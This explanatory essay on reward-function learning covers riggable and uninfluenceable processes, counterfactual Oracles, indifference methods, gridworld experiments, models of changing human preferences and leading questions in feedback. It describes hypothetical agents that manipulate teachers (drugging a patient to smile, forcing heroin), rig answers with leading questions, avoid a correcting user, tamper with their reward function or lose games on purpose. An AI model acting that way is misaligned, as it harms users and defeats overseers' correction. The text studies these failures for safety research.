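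The network learnt only from erased predictions, and its error on them fell to zero. Its error on published predictions stayed above zero, because each profitable company made 30% more than the network predicted when the prediction was published. If every company comes up equally often, the mean squared error on published predictions is about 19.

An Oracle scored on published predictions would instead aim for a prediction that makes itself true. For the company that would have made 6, it would predict 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. It would be more accurate than the counterfactual Oracle, but only because its prediction had changed the company's profit.

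After an erasure, the default must actually hold, meaning that users read no answer to the question. If they instead ask a second Oracle the same question and read its answer, the first Oracle may anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read a prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again.

Erasures also cannot be too rare. In a comment on *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs. An Oracle asked to suppose that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred might find it more plausible that its picture of the world was wrong.

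*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the planning world, the model the system uses to choose its answer. Users can then read every answer, but they lose the real erasures that the system could have used to check its predictions against what happened.

### Correcting the average

Unriggability is a condition on averages, so designers can restore it with arithmetic. In an appendix, Armstrong and colleagues describe how to do so, starting from a default policy $\pi$. The repair works forward from the empty history, one round at a time. For each history $h_m$ and possible next action $a$, it calculates

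$$T(h_m a) = e'(h_m) - \sum_o P(o \mid h_m a, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_m a o, \pi, \xi)$$

Here $e'(h_m)$ is the expected reward function at $h_m$ under the process as repaired so far. At the start, it is what the agent would expect to learn by following $\pi$. The sum is what the agent would expect under the original process if it took action $a$ now and followed $\pi$ afterwards. The difference, $T$, is also a reward function. The repair adds $T$ to every reward function that the original process might return after that action, so the expectation after each action equals the expectation before it.

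The appendix gives an example with one round, two actions and two equally likely observations, $o$ and $o'$. After action $a$, the reward function is $R$ whatever the agent observes, while after $a'$ it is either $R$ or $R'$, depending on the observation. This process is riggable because the agent's action determines whether the expected reward function is $R$ or $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$.

If the default is $a$, the agent's initial expectation is $R$, so action $a'$ needs the correction

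$$T(a') = R - \left(\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'\right) = \tfrac12 R - \tfrac12 R'$$

The next table also shows what happens if the default is $a'$, which the appendix doesn't calculate.

| Action and observation | Original process | Repaired, default $a$ | Repaired, default $a'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $o$ or $o'$ | $R$ | $R$ | $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$ |
| $a'$, then $o$ | $R$ | $\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$ | $R$ |
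| $a'$, then $o'$ | $R'$ | $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$ | $R'$ |

As with the parents, the result depends on the default. If the default is $a$, an agent that takes action $a'$ and sees $o$ gets a reward function with a negative weight on $R'$, so it gains by doing badly according to $R'$. If the default is $a'$, the negative weight disappears, and the action that used to force $R$ now leaves the agent evenly split.

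The repair and the counterfactual construction agree for the child who knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". With the mother as the default, the repair adds $R_B - R_D$ to whatever the child learns from its father, so his answer of "doctor" gives $R_D + (R_B - R_D) = R_B$.

The repair and the counterfactual construction give different results if all four worlds are equally likely. The child's process is then already unriggable, so every correction is zero and the repair changes nothing. The child still takes the first answer as final, whichever parent gives it, whereas under the counterfactual construction it follows only what its mother would say.

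The repair doesn't help with the agent that swaps its reward functions and loses at chess on purpose, either, because that process is also unriggable. The counterfactual construction does help, if the default is to leave the reward functions alone and the agent's prior correctly describes an ordinary coin. Suppose the agent swaps and then plays white, which means the coin landed heads. The coin would also have landed heads without the swap, and the agent would then have received $R_{\text{white}}$. The construction therefore gives it $R_{\text{white}}$, so it tries to win.

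### Making an agent indifferent

The algebraic repair resembles *indifference* methods, which adjust an agent's rewards so that it gains nothing by changing some event, such as someone switching it off or giving it a new reward function. Armstrong had already used the idea in 2015 for an agent with no motive to manipulate the choice of its values.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) explains several of these methods with a robot at a concert. At the entrance, the robot decides who gets a wristband showing that they are 18 or over. It gives everybody a wristband because it will later work at the bar, where it earns reward by serving drinks to people with wristbands.

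One remedy is a *corrective reward*. When the agent's reward function changes, the agent receives the future reward it could have expected under the old function, minus what it can expect under the new one. Suppose the robot is first rewarded only for its work at the entrance, then only for serving drinks once it moves to the bar. The correction cancels what the robot would have gained at the bar from handing out extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough.

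The same calculation works for the child with a penalty of 1 for asking its mother. Suppose the child starts with $R_B$ and switches to $R_D$ if it asks its father. The correction for switching is 10 − 1 = 9, so asking him is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 9 for asking the mother. The child therefore asks its father and no longer takes a loss to avoid his answer. A corrective reward is a number and the repair in the appendix adds a whole reward function, but both compensate for a difference that would otherwise give the agent a reason to steer the learning process.

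An indifferent agent also has no reason to protect its corrective reward. *'Indifference' methods* notes that this reward is unstable because the agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting it.

The same work includes a *policy counterfactual*, which uses a default policy as Armstrong and colleagues do. The robot's reward for serving someone depends on whether that person would have had a wristband if the robot always checked ID. With this reward, the robot gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Always checking ID is a good default because it would put wristbands on the right people. It would be a poor policy to follow, since the robot loses reward for bothering people, but the robot doesn't have to follow it.

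A policy counterfactual is unsuitable when people need actual control over the agent, because what they do now doesn't change what would have happened under the default. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* offers a *causal counterfactual* for these cases. A human checks the ID of about one attendee in a hundred, and the robot's rewards at the bar depend on what those checks find. The robot can't affect how likely each finding is, so it again serves only people it believes are old enough. Like an erasure event, the check is rare but really happens.

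### The gridworld experiment

Armstrong and colleagues compared the counterfactual construction with the original learning process in their gridworld, which is four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, one square east of its father and two squares west of its mother. The money is directly north of the start and the stethoscope directly south. An episode ends when the agent reaches the money or the stethoscope, or walks into a wall.

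As before, the money gives a banker a reward of 10, the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and each turn subtracts 0.1. An agent that visits neither parent continues to assign equal probability to the two careers.

The agent's state combines its position with what it believes about its reward function. There are 12 squares and three possible beliefs (certain of $R_B$, certain of $R_D$, or evenly split), which makes 36 states. The agents used Q-learning, with an exploration rate of 0.1 and at most ten steps per episode. On the $n$th update of its estimate for an action in a given state, an agent gave the new result a weight of $1/n$. Armstrong and colleagues ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each set-up and plotted the average estimated values.

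Q-learning suits this task even when the process is riggable. The two reward functions differ only in the reward they give for the object the agent collects, and collecting an object ends the episode, so the agent never has to revise the value of an earlier action.

For each of four priors, a *standard agent* used the original process $\rho$, and a *counterfactual agent* used $\rho_\pi$. The default policy was to go east three times, which took the agent to its mother and then into the wall. The right reward function for the counterfactual agent was therefore the one its mother would name. Armstrong and colleagues stipulated that this reward function was also the correct one for judging both agents.

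| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best policy | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Any of the four pairs, equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and follows her answer: 5.0 |
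| The same as each other, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | Does the same: 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent asks a pointless question. Its mother always says "banker", but $\rho$ makes the agent certain of $R_B$ only after it hears her say so. The agent therefore takes five turns to finish a task it could finish in one. Going straight to the money would score 0.4 more under either reward function, so the agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

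When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent refuses to ask. If it asks its father, it can earn only 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it asks nobody, it still gives the banker's reward function a probability of 1/2, and the money is worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to it. By the correct reward function, the money is worth nothing and the agent has lost 0.1. But going straight to the money is the best possible policy under $R_B$, so this isn't a certain loss under every reward function. An agent can therefore refuse to learn without meeting the strict definition of sacrificing reward.

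The agent has no model of its parents. It learns to avoid asking them because the episodes in which it asked went worse. But it had many episodes in the same world to learn this, and an agent with only one episode would have to predict the answer.

When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to ask its mother, because asking her is worth 5.0, compared with 4.9 for taking the money without asking. If she were one square further away, the trip would take two more turns and the agent would do better not to ask. An uninfluenceable process removes the motive to avoid an unwelcome answer, but the time needed to get an answer can still outweigh its value. Q-learning was slow to find the best policies under this prior, probably because their values differ by a few tenths while the returns from individual episodes differ by about 9.

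The experiment is a toy test that leaves out the hardest part of the construction, which is working out what the agent's mother would have said. In the first two rows of the table, the counterfactual agent starts out certain of the correct reward function, and Q-learning only has to find a route. The results therefore show what an agent gains from knowing the counterfactual, but not whether it could have worked out the counterfactual itself.

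The counterfactual agent also has the advantage of being judged by the reward function it was built to pursue. Suppose the father's answer were correct instead, and the default policy stayed the same. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the standard agent would earn its full 5.2. The counterfactual agent would still ask its mother, and it would earn

$$\tfrac14(9.5 + 0.5 - 0.5 - 0.5) = 2.25$$

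When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", both agents would collect the wrong object. The counterfactual agent would still lead by 0.4, scoring −0.1 to the standard agent's −0.5, because it wastes fewer turns. When both parents would say "doctor", the counterfactual agent earns 0.9 and the standard agent −0.1, whichever parent is right.

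## Does uninfluenceable learning lead to the right values?

Armstrong and colleagues could score their gridworld agents because they had stipulated that the mother's answer was correct. Outside an experiment, nobody supplies the correct reward function. If a learning process is uninfluenceable, some fact about the environment determines what the agent should want, but it may be the wrong fact. Uninfluenceability also doesn't limit what the agent does to people once it has learnt that fact. And it isn't clear that human values are facts of this kind.

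### Learning the wrong thing reliably

Near the end of *Reward function learning*, Armstrong warns that an uninfluenceable process can be useless. He points out that a process that always returns the same reward function is uninfluenceable because it never learns anything. "Ask the infant" and a process that finds out what an adult wants and then does the opposite are also uninfluenceable.

The reversed process is uninfluenceable because some $\eta$ reproduces it. For a child whose parents always agree, this $\eta$ assigns $R_D$ to world BB and $R_B$ to world DD. A child who hears "banker" still rules out world DD, but now becomes certain of $R_D$. The child has learnt its parents' preference, which it couldn't change, and this leads it to go to medical school even though they wanted a banker.

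We can work out what such processes would lose in the same gridworld. Suppose the parents always agree, both answers are equally likely, and the parents' answer is correct. In the last row of the table, an infant who answers at random replaces the father, and the agent treats the infant's answer as already fixed but unknown.

| What settles the reward function | What the agent does | Its own estimate | True reward |
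|---|---|---|---|
| The father's answer | Asks him and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Nothing (it is always $R_B$) | Takes the money at once | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| The opposite of the father's answer | Asks him and collects the other object | 5.2 | −0.3 |
| The infant's answer | Asks the infant and follows the answer | 5.2 | 2.45 |

All four processes are uninfluenceable. The agents' own estimates don't help a designer choose between them, because the agent that never learns has the highest estimate and the reversed agent has the same estimate as the correct one.

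Armstrong concludes that designers must know exactly what a process leads the agent to learn, as well as whether it has good formal properties. This is difficult even when they have chosen a sensible source. Armstrong and colleagues note that if the process is "asking a parent", someone has to define "asking" and "parent". They connect this with the *symbol grounding problem*, which is how to tie a symbol inside a system to the thing it is supposed to stand for. If the definition were loose enough to include a recording of the mother's voice, the agent could make something that counted as its mother.

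The designers would also have to get the learning process right in advance. The 2020 paper concludes that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. But the main reason to learn online was to let people correct mistakes. The counterfactual construction doesn't remove this conflict, because an agent that follows the corrections people would have made under a default policy can ignore the corrections they actually make.

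### An agent that counts smiles

Suppose a family is choosing between two reward functions for a care robot, one that counts the patient's smiles and one that counts his steps. The family writes down its choice and seals it in an envelope the day before the robot arrives. The robot opens the envelope, reads "smiles", and injects the patient with a drug that makes him smile all day. Its learning process was uninfluenceable, and it correctly learnt what the family had written.

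A reader of the 2020 paper raised this objection with a simpler case, in which the agent has nothing to learn. Let $R_s$ be a reward function that measures how much the human teacher smiles over the whole history, and let the process always return $R_s$, so that $P(R_s \mid h_n, \rho) = 1$ for every complete history $h_n$. The agent can't rig this process, but it has a strong incentive to drug its teacher.

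Even when a learning process is uninfluenceable, the agent's final reward depends on the history, which includes the teacher's face. Uninfluenceability prevents the agent from influencing which reward function it learns, but the agent can still manipulate the teacher's mind, like any other part of the environment.

As a defender could point out, $R_s$ is a bad reward function, and an agent that had learnt to count drugging as harm would leave the teacher alone. However, the 2020 paper introduces its two properties as a response to agents that manipulate the people teaching them. An uninfluenceable process removes only one motive for such manipulation, which is to change the reward function the agent learns. Whether the agent has other motives depends on which reward function it learns.

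The reader therefore expected the paper's mathematical route to be a dead end, though he might still want an agent to have the property. He tentatively suggested adding constraints, using a model that separates the teacher's state of mind, or at least some of its effects, from the rest of the environment. Designers could then use something like the indifference methods to remove the agent's incentive to change the separated part. He cited counterfactual planning and the causal models of Everitt and colleagues as examples of this separation.

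He would also look for useful constraints on the actual environment first, and put them into the agent's prior only if the environment lacked them. The theorem on equivalent processes gives this advice some support, because it shows that an agent that loses at chess on purpose can count as uninfluenceable merely by having a prior over worlds that can't exist.

However, an agent with no incentive to change the teacher's mind would make a poor tutor, since a tutor is supposed to change what its pupil thinks. The model would have to specify which changes to the mind the agent may seek, and separating off the mind doesn't do that.

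### Do values exist before reflection?

An uninfluenceable learning process also needs some fact to learn. The question of whether human values are such a fact came up in the comments on Armstrong's 2017 post *Uninfluenceable learning agents*.

One commenter contrasted an optimistic and a pessimistic view of value learning. An optimist, such as the researchers Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in the commenter's example, would say that the starting state should obviously determine the result. The standard methods, on this view, already treat a person's true values as settled, so there is no need for a formalism that allows anything else. A pessimist would answer that people's ultimate values don't exist at the start, because people construct them over time by reflecting. On this view, a model that treats those values as the cause of present behaviour is inaccurate and will learn the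 wrong ones. Designers would have to *interpret* people instead, and somehow keep the agent from steering the interpretation.

A second commenter asked what "exist" meant here. They argued that values are implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, and that the algorithm comes before the behaviour it produces. We can interpret the same algorithm as pursuing several incompatible goals, but the commenter thought some interpretations are more natural than others, and that a preference for simple explanations should pick out the ones we'd accept. They also argued against the pessimist that if my values appear only at the end of a long reflection, I have no reason to care how it turns out. If I do care, I must already have a value that gives me a reason to, so in effect my values exist now.

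The first commenter partly conceded the point, but distinguished *narrow* values from *ambitious* ones. Narrow values concern things like whether you are having a nice time or are in control of your AI systems. Ambitious values concern how the universe should be in the long run, and they have to be coherent. Many narrow values plausibly exist at the start, including caring about the result of one's own reflection, but ambitious values come only at the end. The brain's algorithm produces both behaviour and ambitious values, but the ambitious values don't produce the behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from what people do, assumes that ambitious values do produce behaviour.

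Both commenters agree that the algorithm is there from the start, which is enough to define an $\eta$. It could assign to each environment the values that a person with this brain would reach after ten years of reflection, but the definition would also have to specify where the person spends those years and with whom. Armstrong remarked in the same thread that narrow learning gives the same result in many counterfactual situations, while ambitious learning depends much more on their details. The choice of default policy may hardly matter if the agent is trying to learn whether someone is in pain, but it could determine the answer if the agent is trying to learn how the far future should go.

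The first commenter also doubted that ambitious value learning was worth the trouble. If designers trust some process of reflection enough to let it define people's values, they could use it directly to choose actions. Another reader, who wasn't sure of having understood Russell, took his view to be that people have preferences about how to deliberate, and that an agent should learn those preferences and then carry out the deliberation. This question is narrower, and more likely to have an answer before the agent arrives. The agent would still have to recognise deliberation that people would endorse.

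### What a question does to the person who answers it

Armstrong's own doubts begin with a more ordinary case than long reflection, that of an AI asking people about their preferences. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, he writes that the AI learns something about those preferences, the people learn something about them too, and the people also form new ones. He thinks nobody can cleanly separate these three effects. He also thinks we need the new preferences, because the existing ones are messy, contradictory and incomplete, but that forming them gives an AI an opportunity to manipulate people.

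The reader he was answering thought the effects could be separated. Suppose a person labels descriptions of the world with how much they would value each one, and a program fits a regression to these labels. The labels alone determine what the program concludes. In the same way, Netflix can't base its recommendations on what someone once rented from Blockbuster unless it has Blockbuster's data. People will form new preferences, but the AI doesn't have to forecast them. It can act on its best current guess and stay open to whatever changes they make. To help people sort out their preferences, it would ask for the most informative labels.

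Armstrong objected to this last step. Suppose people's answers to some series of questions would lead to the conclusion that they want the AI to lobotomise them into permanently drugged pleasure-seekers. Those answers would be extremely informative, so an AI looking for the most informative questions would have an incentive to find that series.

The reader divided the possibilities by how likely the AI thinks it is that people want a lobotomy. If it thinks the chance is very low, it has little to gain by asking. If it is unsure, we *want* it to ask before doing anything. If it is wrongly confident that they do, the designers have already failed by letting it form confident false beliefs.

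This answer works if the person would give the same reply however the AI led up to the question. The regression is separate from everything except its labels, but the person who supplies the labels has just answered the earlier questions, which may have changed their mind. Even if the AI doesn't foresee this effect, the program will record the resulting preference as if the person had always held it.

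### Strawberries and heroin

Suppose someone feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and correctly says they wouldn't enjoy them. An AI knows that after a few tries strawberries would become their favourite food. It gently argues for giving strawberries a chance, and the person gives in and comes to love them. Armstrong thinks this seems fine, but it doesn't seem fine if we replace the strawberries with heroin.

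We don't want an AI to force heroin on anyone, but we don't mind if it argues someone into trying a fruit. We also don't want it to prevent people from ever changing their tastes, which would be the safest course if every change counted as manipulation. The difference between acceptable and unacceptable changes seems to lie in how the AI brings them about, but Armstrong writes that for a powerful enough AI, forcing and arguing might be almost the same thing. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) had already asked what happens when a pleasant ten-minute conversation is the same thing as brainwashing. Our moral intuitions and laws, which treat such a conversation as harmless, developed in a world where no human could overwhelm most other people that quickly.

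Armstrong concludes that an AI needs *bridging assumptions*, which connect what people do with what they prefer. Without them, no amount of observation determines a person's preferences. Someone who picks cake over death may want cake and choose well, but someone who wanted death and always chose badly would also pick cake. An agent that adopts the second interpretation will do the opposite of what people ask, like the reversed process above, and nothing they choose will contradict that interpretation.

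A natural bridging assumption is that people know what they want and act on it, more or less rationally. Models of assistance games often assume this. Now suppose the AI works out that a certain person would refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but would ask for more if someone had forced it on them. If both reactions express what the person really wants, the following reward function fits them:

$$R = I_{\text{asked}}\, R_{\text{no heroin}} + I_{\text{forced}}\, R_{\text{heroin}}$$

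Here $I_{\text{asked}}$ is 1 if the AI asks first and 0 otherwise, and $I_{\text{forced}}$ is 1 if it forces heroin on the person before asking. If people who crave heroin are easier to satisfy, the best plan is to force heroin on the person instead of asking first. The AI can work this out without seeing either reaction, as long as it can predict both. A process that returns this $R$ from the start is uninfluenceable because $R$ is a single fixed reward function, but $R$ still rewards the AI for changing the person.

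Armstrong argues that designers can't simply forbid reward functions that consist of several conditional parts, because ordinary desires have the same form. People want food when they are hungry but not when they are full, and an AI that serves both wants behaves just like one whose single aim is to reduce hunger. Similarly, a surgical AI might value operating if the patient consents and leaving the patient alone otherwise. If it knows the operation would help, it will try to persuade the patient, as a good doctor might.

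A truer assumption would be that people have an imperfect idea of what they want and are biased in how they act on it. Armstrong accepts this assumption but calls it massively underdefined. It doesn't specify how people's ideas are imperfect, which of their actions are biased, or what counts as the same person after, say, brain surgery. He concludes that giving an AI a prior over human preferences achieves very little by itself, since nearly all the difficulty lies in how the AI should update it. The AI needs a joint prior over people's reward functions and the ways they might behave.

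Researchers have tried to detect manipulation without first solving these problems. One proposal relies on how much effort it takes to reshape someone. If an AI wanted to turn a person into a fanatic for some goal, a small change in the AI's own goal would lead it to produce a different kind of fanatic. The proposal would therefore count a process as honest if the person's final values don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values. This test could expose an AI that spreads its own cause. It seems less likely to expose one that makes people easy to please, because contented people might be convenient for AIs with many different goals.

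### A model in which preferences change

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) test whether these problems would disappear if the AI knew enough about people. They assume that the AI knows everything relevant: every reward function a person might come to have, and exactly how its own actions would move the person from one to another. They then ask what the AI should do.

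Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *dynamic reward* Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a person with a *cognitive state*, $\theta$, which includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ comes with its own reward function, $R_\theta$. After an action $a_t$, the probability of what comes next is

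$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

where $s$ is the state of the outside world. So the AI's action can change the person as well as the world, and two cognitive states can give the same event different scores. If no policy is best by every reward function the person might reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and if the AI then does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. In that state Bob gives each showing −100. As a conspiracy theorist he gives it 100. Suppose that doing nothing always scores 0 and that there are five steps. The value of showing him conspiracy theories every time then depends on which Bob is judging:

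| Who judges | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 5 × (−100) | −500 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 4 × 100 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 5 × 100 | 500 |

An AI that scores everything by Bob's final judgement has a riggable learning process, like an agent told to maximise whatever an envelope will contain in an hour. Scoring each step by Bob's current view is also riggable, because the AI can change the views used to score later steps. An AI that uses Bob's *initial* judgement has an uninfluenceable process, because it cannot change what he thought at the start, and in this case it does not interfere with him.

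But suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learnt his reward function. The same uninfluenceable process would then make the AI show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovered by chance and asked it to stop, the AI would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the AI on Bob's present views wouldn't necessarily help, because once locked in, he may ask to stay that way.

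An AI that follows a person's initial judgement can also lead them to abandon that judgement. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. An AI that follows his original judgement makes him a poet and keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues show that such a policy can leave a person arbitrarily unhappy with what the AI is doing for them.

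### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could have in such a setting. The third column below shows whether the AI can change which judgements count. This is the same idea as in "riggable" and "uninfluenceable", although they don't use those terms.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Can the AI change which judgements count? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
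| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Yes | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Locks Bob in, makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person's would have been at each step without the AI | No | Can still make Derek miserable |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, if the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Not allowed to | Often permits only inaction |
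| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Not within that step | Clickbait, and a less capable AI |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen reward function | No | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | That of every reward function the person could reach | No | Often permits only inaction |

The natural shifts reward is close to Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual construction with inaction as the default policy. At each step, it takes the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that the person might have had if the AI had never acted. Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without the AI, so the AI still pushes him into it. An AI with this objective also doesn't aim to help people develop in better ways than they would have by themselves, even though that may be the whole purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot.

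The constrained version is stricter: it forbids any policy that changes the probabilities of the different paths a person's reward functions might take. But it still constrains only probabilities, so it has the same weakness as unriggability. Suppose Bob has an even chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist without the AI, and the AI can reverse the outcome without knowing in advance what it would have been. The reversal changes Bob's views in every case but leaves the probabilities the same, so the constraint permits it.

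Limiting how far ahead the AI looks doesn't reliably help. Converting Bob loses 100 once and gains 100 at every later step, so it raises the total under the real-time objective only if the AI looks at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it, an AI that looks far enough ahead will make the change, because the gain keeps accumulating and the initial loss doesn't. A short horizon can prevent this kind of change, but it encourages clickbait, which wins attention now and loses the user's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further won't.

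Their own proposal is to require that an AI be *unambiguously desirable*. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the total reward expected from policy $\pi$ by the standards of $R_\theta$. The policy must satisfy

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In other words, no version of the person that the AI could bring about may think they would have been better off without it. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved by the standards of one version without getting worse by another's. This protects people far more than unriggability does. An unriggable process prevents only a loss that is certain and that every candidate reward function agrees on, whereas here a single dissenting reward function can veto a policy.

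The veto is also a weakness, because the original Bob objects to every showing and the only policy left is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if this happens in a real application, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. But the same rule would also stop an AI from introducing someone to strawberries if, beforehand, that person would prefer it didn't.

Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe influence that looks desirable. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with strawberries, for instance, Bob's table of totals could stay the same. So even an AI that knows the whole mathematical structure may not be able to identify the right objective from it. They conclude that designers face a trade-off. If an AI is restricted to help that nobody could object to, it may do almost nothing. If its designers instead judge which kinds of influence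 are acceptable, they may get this wrong.

This doesn't prove that no good objective exists, because the eight objectives don't cover every possibility and the examples are deliberately tiny. The model's reward functions also score events in the world but can't directly score a change from one reward function to another. Bob therefore has no explicit way to say that he would mind being talked into something, even though people rely on such preferences when they judge these cases. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of what they owe to each other's future selves.

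### Which changes should count?

More recent work examines the judgements that such a trade-off requires. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift while they are giving feedback to an AI. Some of these changes are legitimate and should affect what the AI learns, while others are illegitimate and perhaps shouldn't. If a person's answers drift gradually, they may be working out what they think, in which case their later answers deserve more weight. Erratic answers may be noise, in which case the training method needs to tolerate it. Designers have to know what caused the change to choose between these remedies.

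That is a bridging assumption in Armstrong's sense, since we infer different preferences from the same answers depending on how we think the person arrived at them. The assumption is harder to make when the AI's own questions may have caused the drift, because someone who is gradually making up their mind could give the same answers as someone whom the AI is gradually persuading.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes alignment that aims only to satisfy the preferences people express, because this standard doesn't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their agreement by shaping what they want. It recommends borrowing from economics, political science and decision theory, which already have formal models of layered and changing preferences.

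Society's values change too, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that personalised assistants ignore this when they take a user's currently inferred preferences as their target. It cites a proposal by Kanwal and Tran (2026) to treat alignment as regulating how AI systems influence changes in human preferences. An AI built on this proposal could help change people's minds, within limits.

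The limits on which changes to people's values count could themselves be uninfluenceable. Designers might fix a rule for this and let the AI learn whatever values people reach through changes the rule allows. The AI would then gain nothing by trying to alter the rule, but it could still look for allowed changes that make people easier to please. The designers would therefore need a rule that lets the AI introduce people to strawberries but not to heroin, even if it only offers the heroin.

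## Which ways of learning from human feedback are riggable?

An assistant can steer what it learns by how it asks, without changing anybody's values. Suppose a user wants either brief or detailed answers, and the assistant thinks the two are equally likely. It earns a reward of 10 for giving brief answers to a user who wants them, 1 for giving detailed answers to a user who wants those, and 0 otherwise.

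The assistant can ask one question before it starts. Users always answer a neutral question ("Do you prefer brief or detailed answers?") truthfully. If the assistant asks a leading question ("Shall I keep it short, as most people prefer?"), every user who wants brief answers says "brief", but so do 60% of those who want detailed ones.

### What an answer means

If the assistant asks the leading question, it hears "brief" with probability ½ + ½ × 0.6 = 0.8. Suppose it takes answers at face value. The two questions are then worth

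$$\text{leading: } 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 8.2 \qquad \text{neutral: } 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$$

So it asks the leading question. It scores only 5.2 on what users really want, because 30% of all users wanted detail but said "brief", and got answers worth nothing to them.

Now suppose the assistant knows how the question affects people and allows for this. When it hears "brief", Bayes' rule raises the probability that the user wants brief answers from 0.5 to only 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. When it hears "detailed", the probability drops to 0. The average is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, where it started. The leading question is now worth

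$$0.8 \times 0.625 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 1 = 5.2$$

and the assistant asks the neutral one, which is still worth 5.5. (Asking nothing and giving brief answers is worth 5.0. The leading question is slightly better than that, because a user who says "detailed" in spite of it must mean it.)

The face-value process is riggable because the leading question changes the expected reward function from an even mixture to one with a weight of 0.8 on brief answers. The second process is uninfluenceable because its $\eta$ assigns to each world the wish the user had before being asked.

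Designers can also influence people's feedback on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes interfaces that change the preferences people express without changing their underlying reward function. Most methods assume that people who compare two recorded clips tend to choose the one with the larger total reward, and the interfaces are meant to bring people's answers closer to that assumption. This can make the answers more informative. But an assistant that earned more reward from some answers than from others would have an incentive to use such an interface to steer people toward the answers that earned it more.

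### Three conditions for rigging

A training scheme gives a system a reason to rig what it learns only if the answer to all of these questions is yes:

1. Does the objective count reward by the reward function that the system will have learnt later?
2. Does planning or training reach past the next update of the reward function?
3. Does the feedback depend on the system's behaviour in a way that the learning process doesn't allow for?

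Whether the process is riggable depends on the feedback. The objective and the horizon determine whether the system has anything to gain from it.

A small gridworld from Everitt and colleagues shows how much depends on the agent's objective. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the square where its user stands, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent change its own reward function.

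| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reward by whatever function is in force at each step | Changes the function to reward both, then gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by its present function, allowing for how a later change would alter its behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Reward by its present function, planning as if that function would never change | Neither avoids the user nor tampers, and ends up gathering diamonds |
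| Reward by the function the user intends, which it has to infer | Goes to the user at once, then gathers diamonds |

The agent in the third row plans as though it will keep pursuing its current goal, so it has no reason to steer updates. Planning this way also wastes effort. The agent may spend several steps moving rocks into the goal area, then receive the correction and have to clear them out to make room for diamonds. The agent in the last row can prepare for a correction.

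Everitt and colleagues also list conditions that are easy to miss. For example, the reward function must be private. If others can see an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

A short horizon can also remove an agent's incentive to control later states or rewards. *MONA* (2025) proves this for an agent trained one step at a time with an overseer's approval.

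### A reward model fixed in advance

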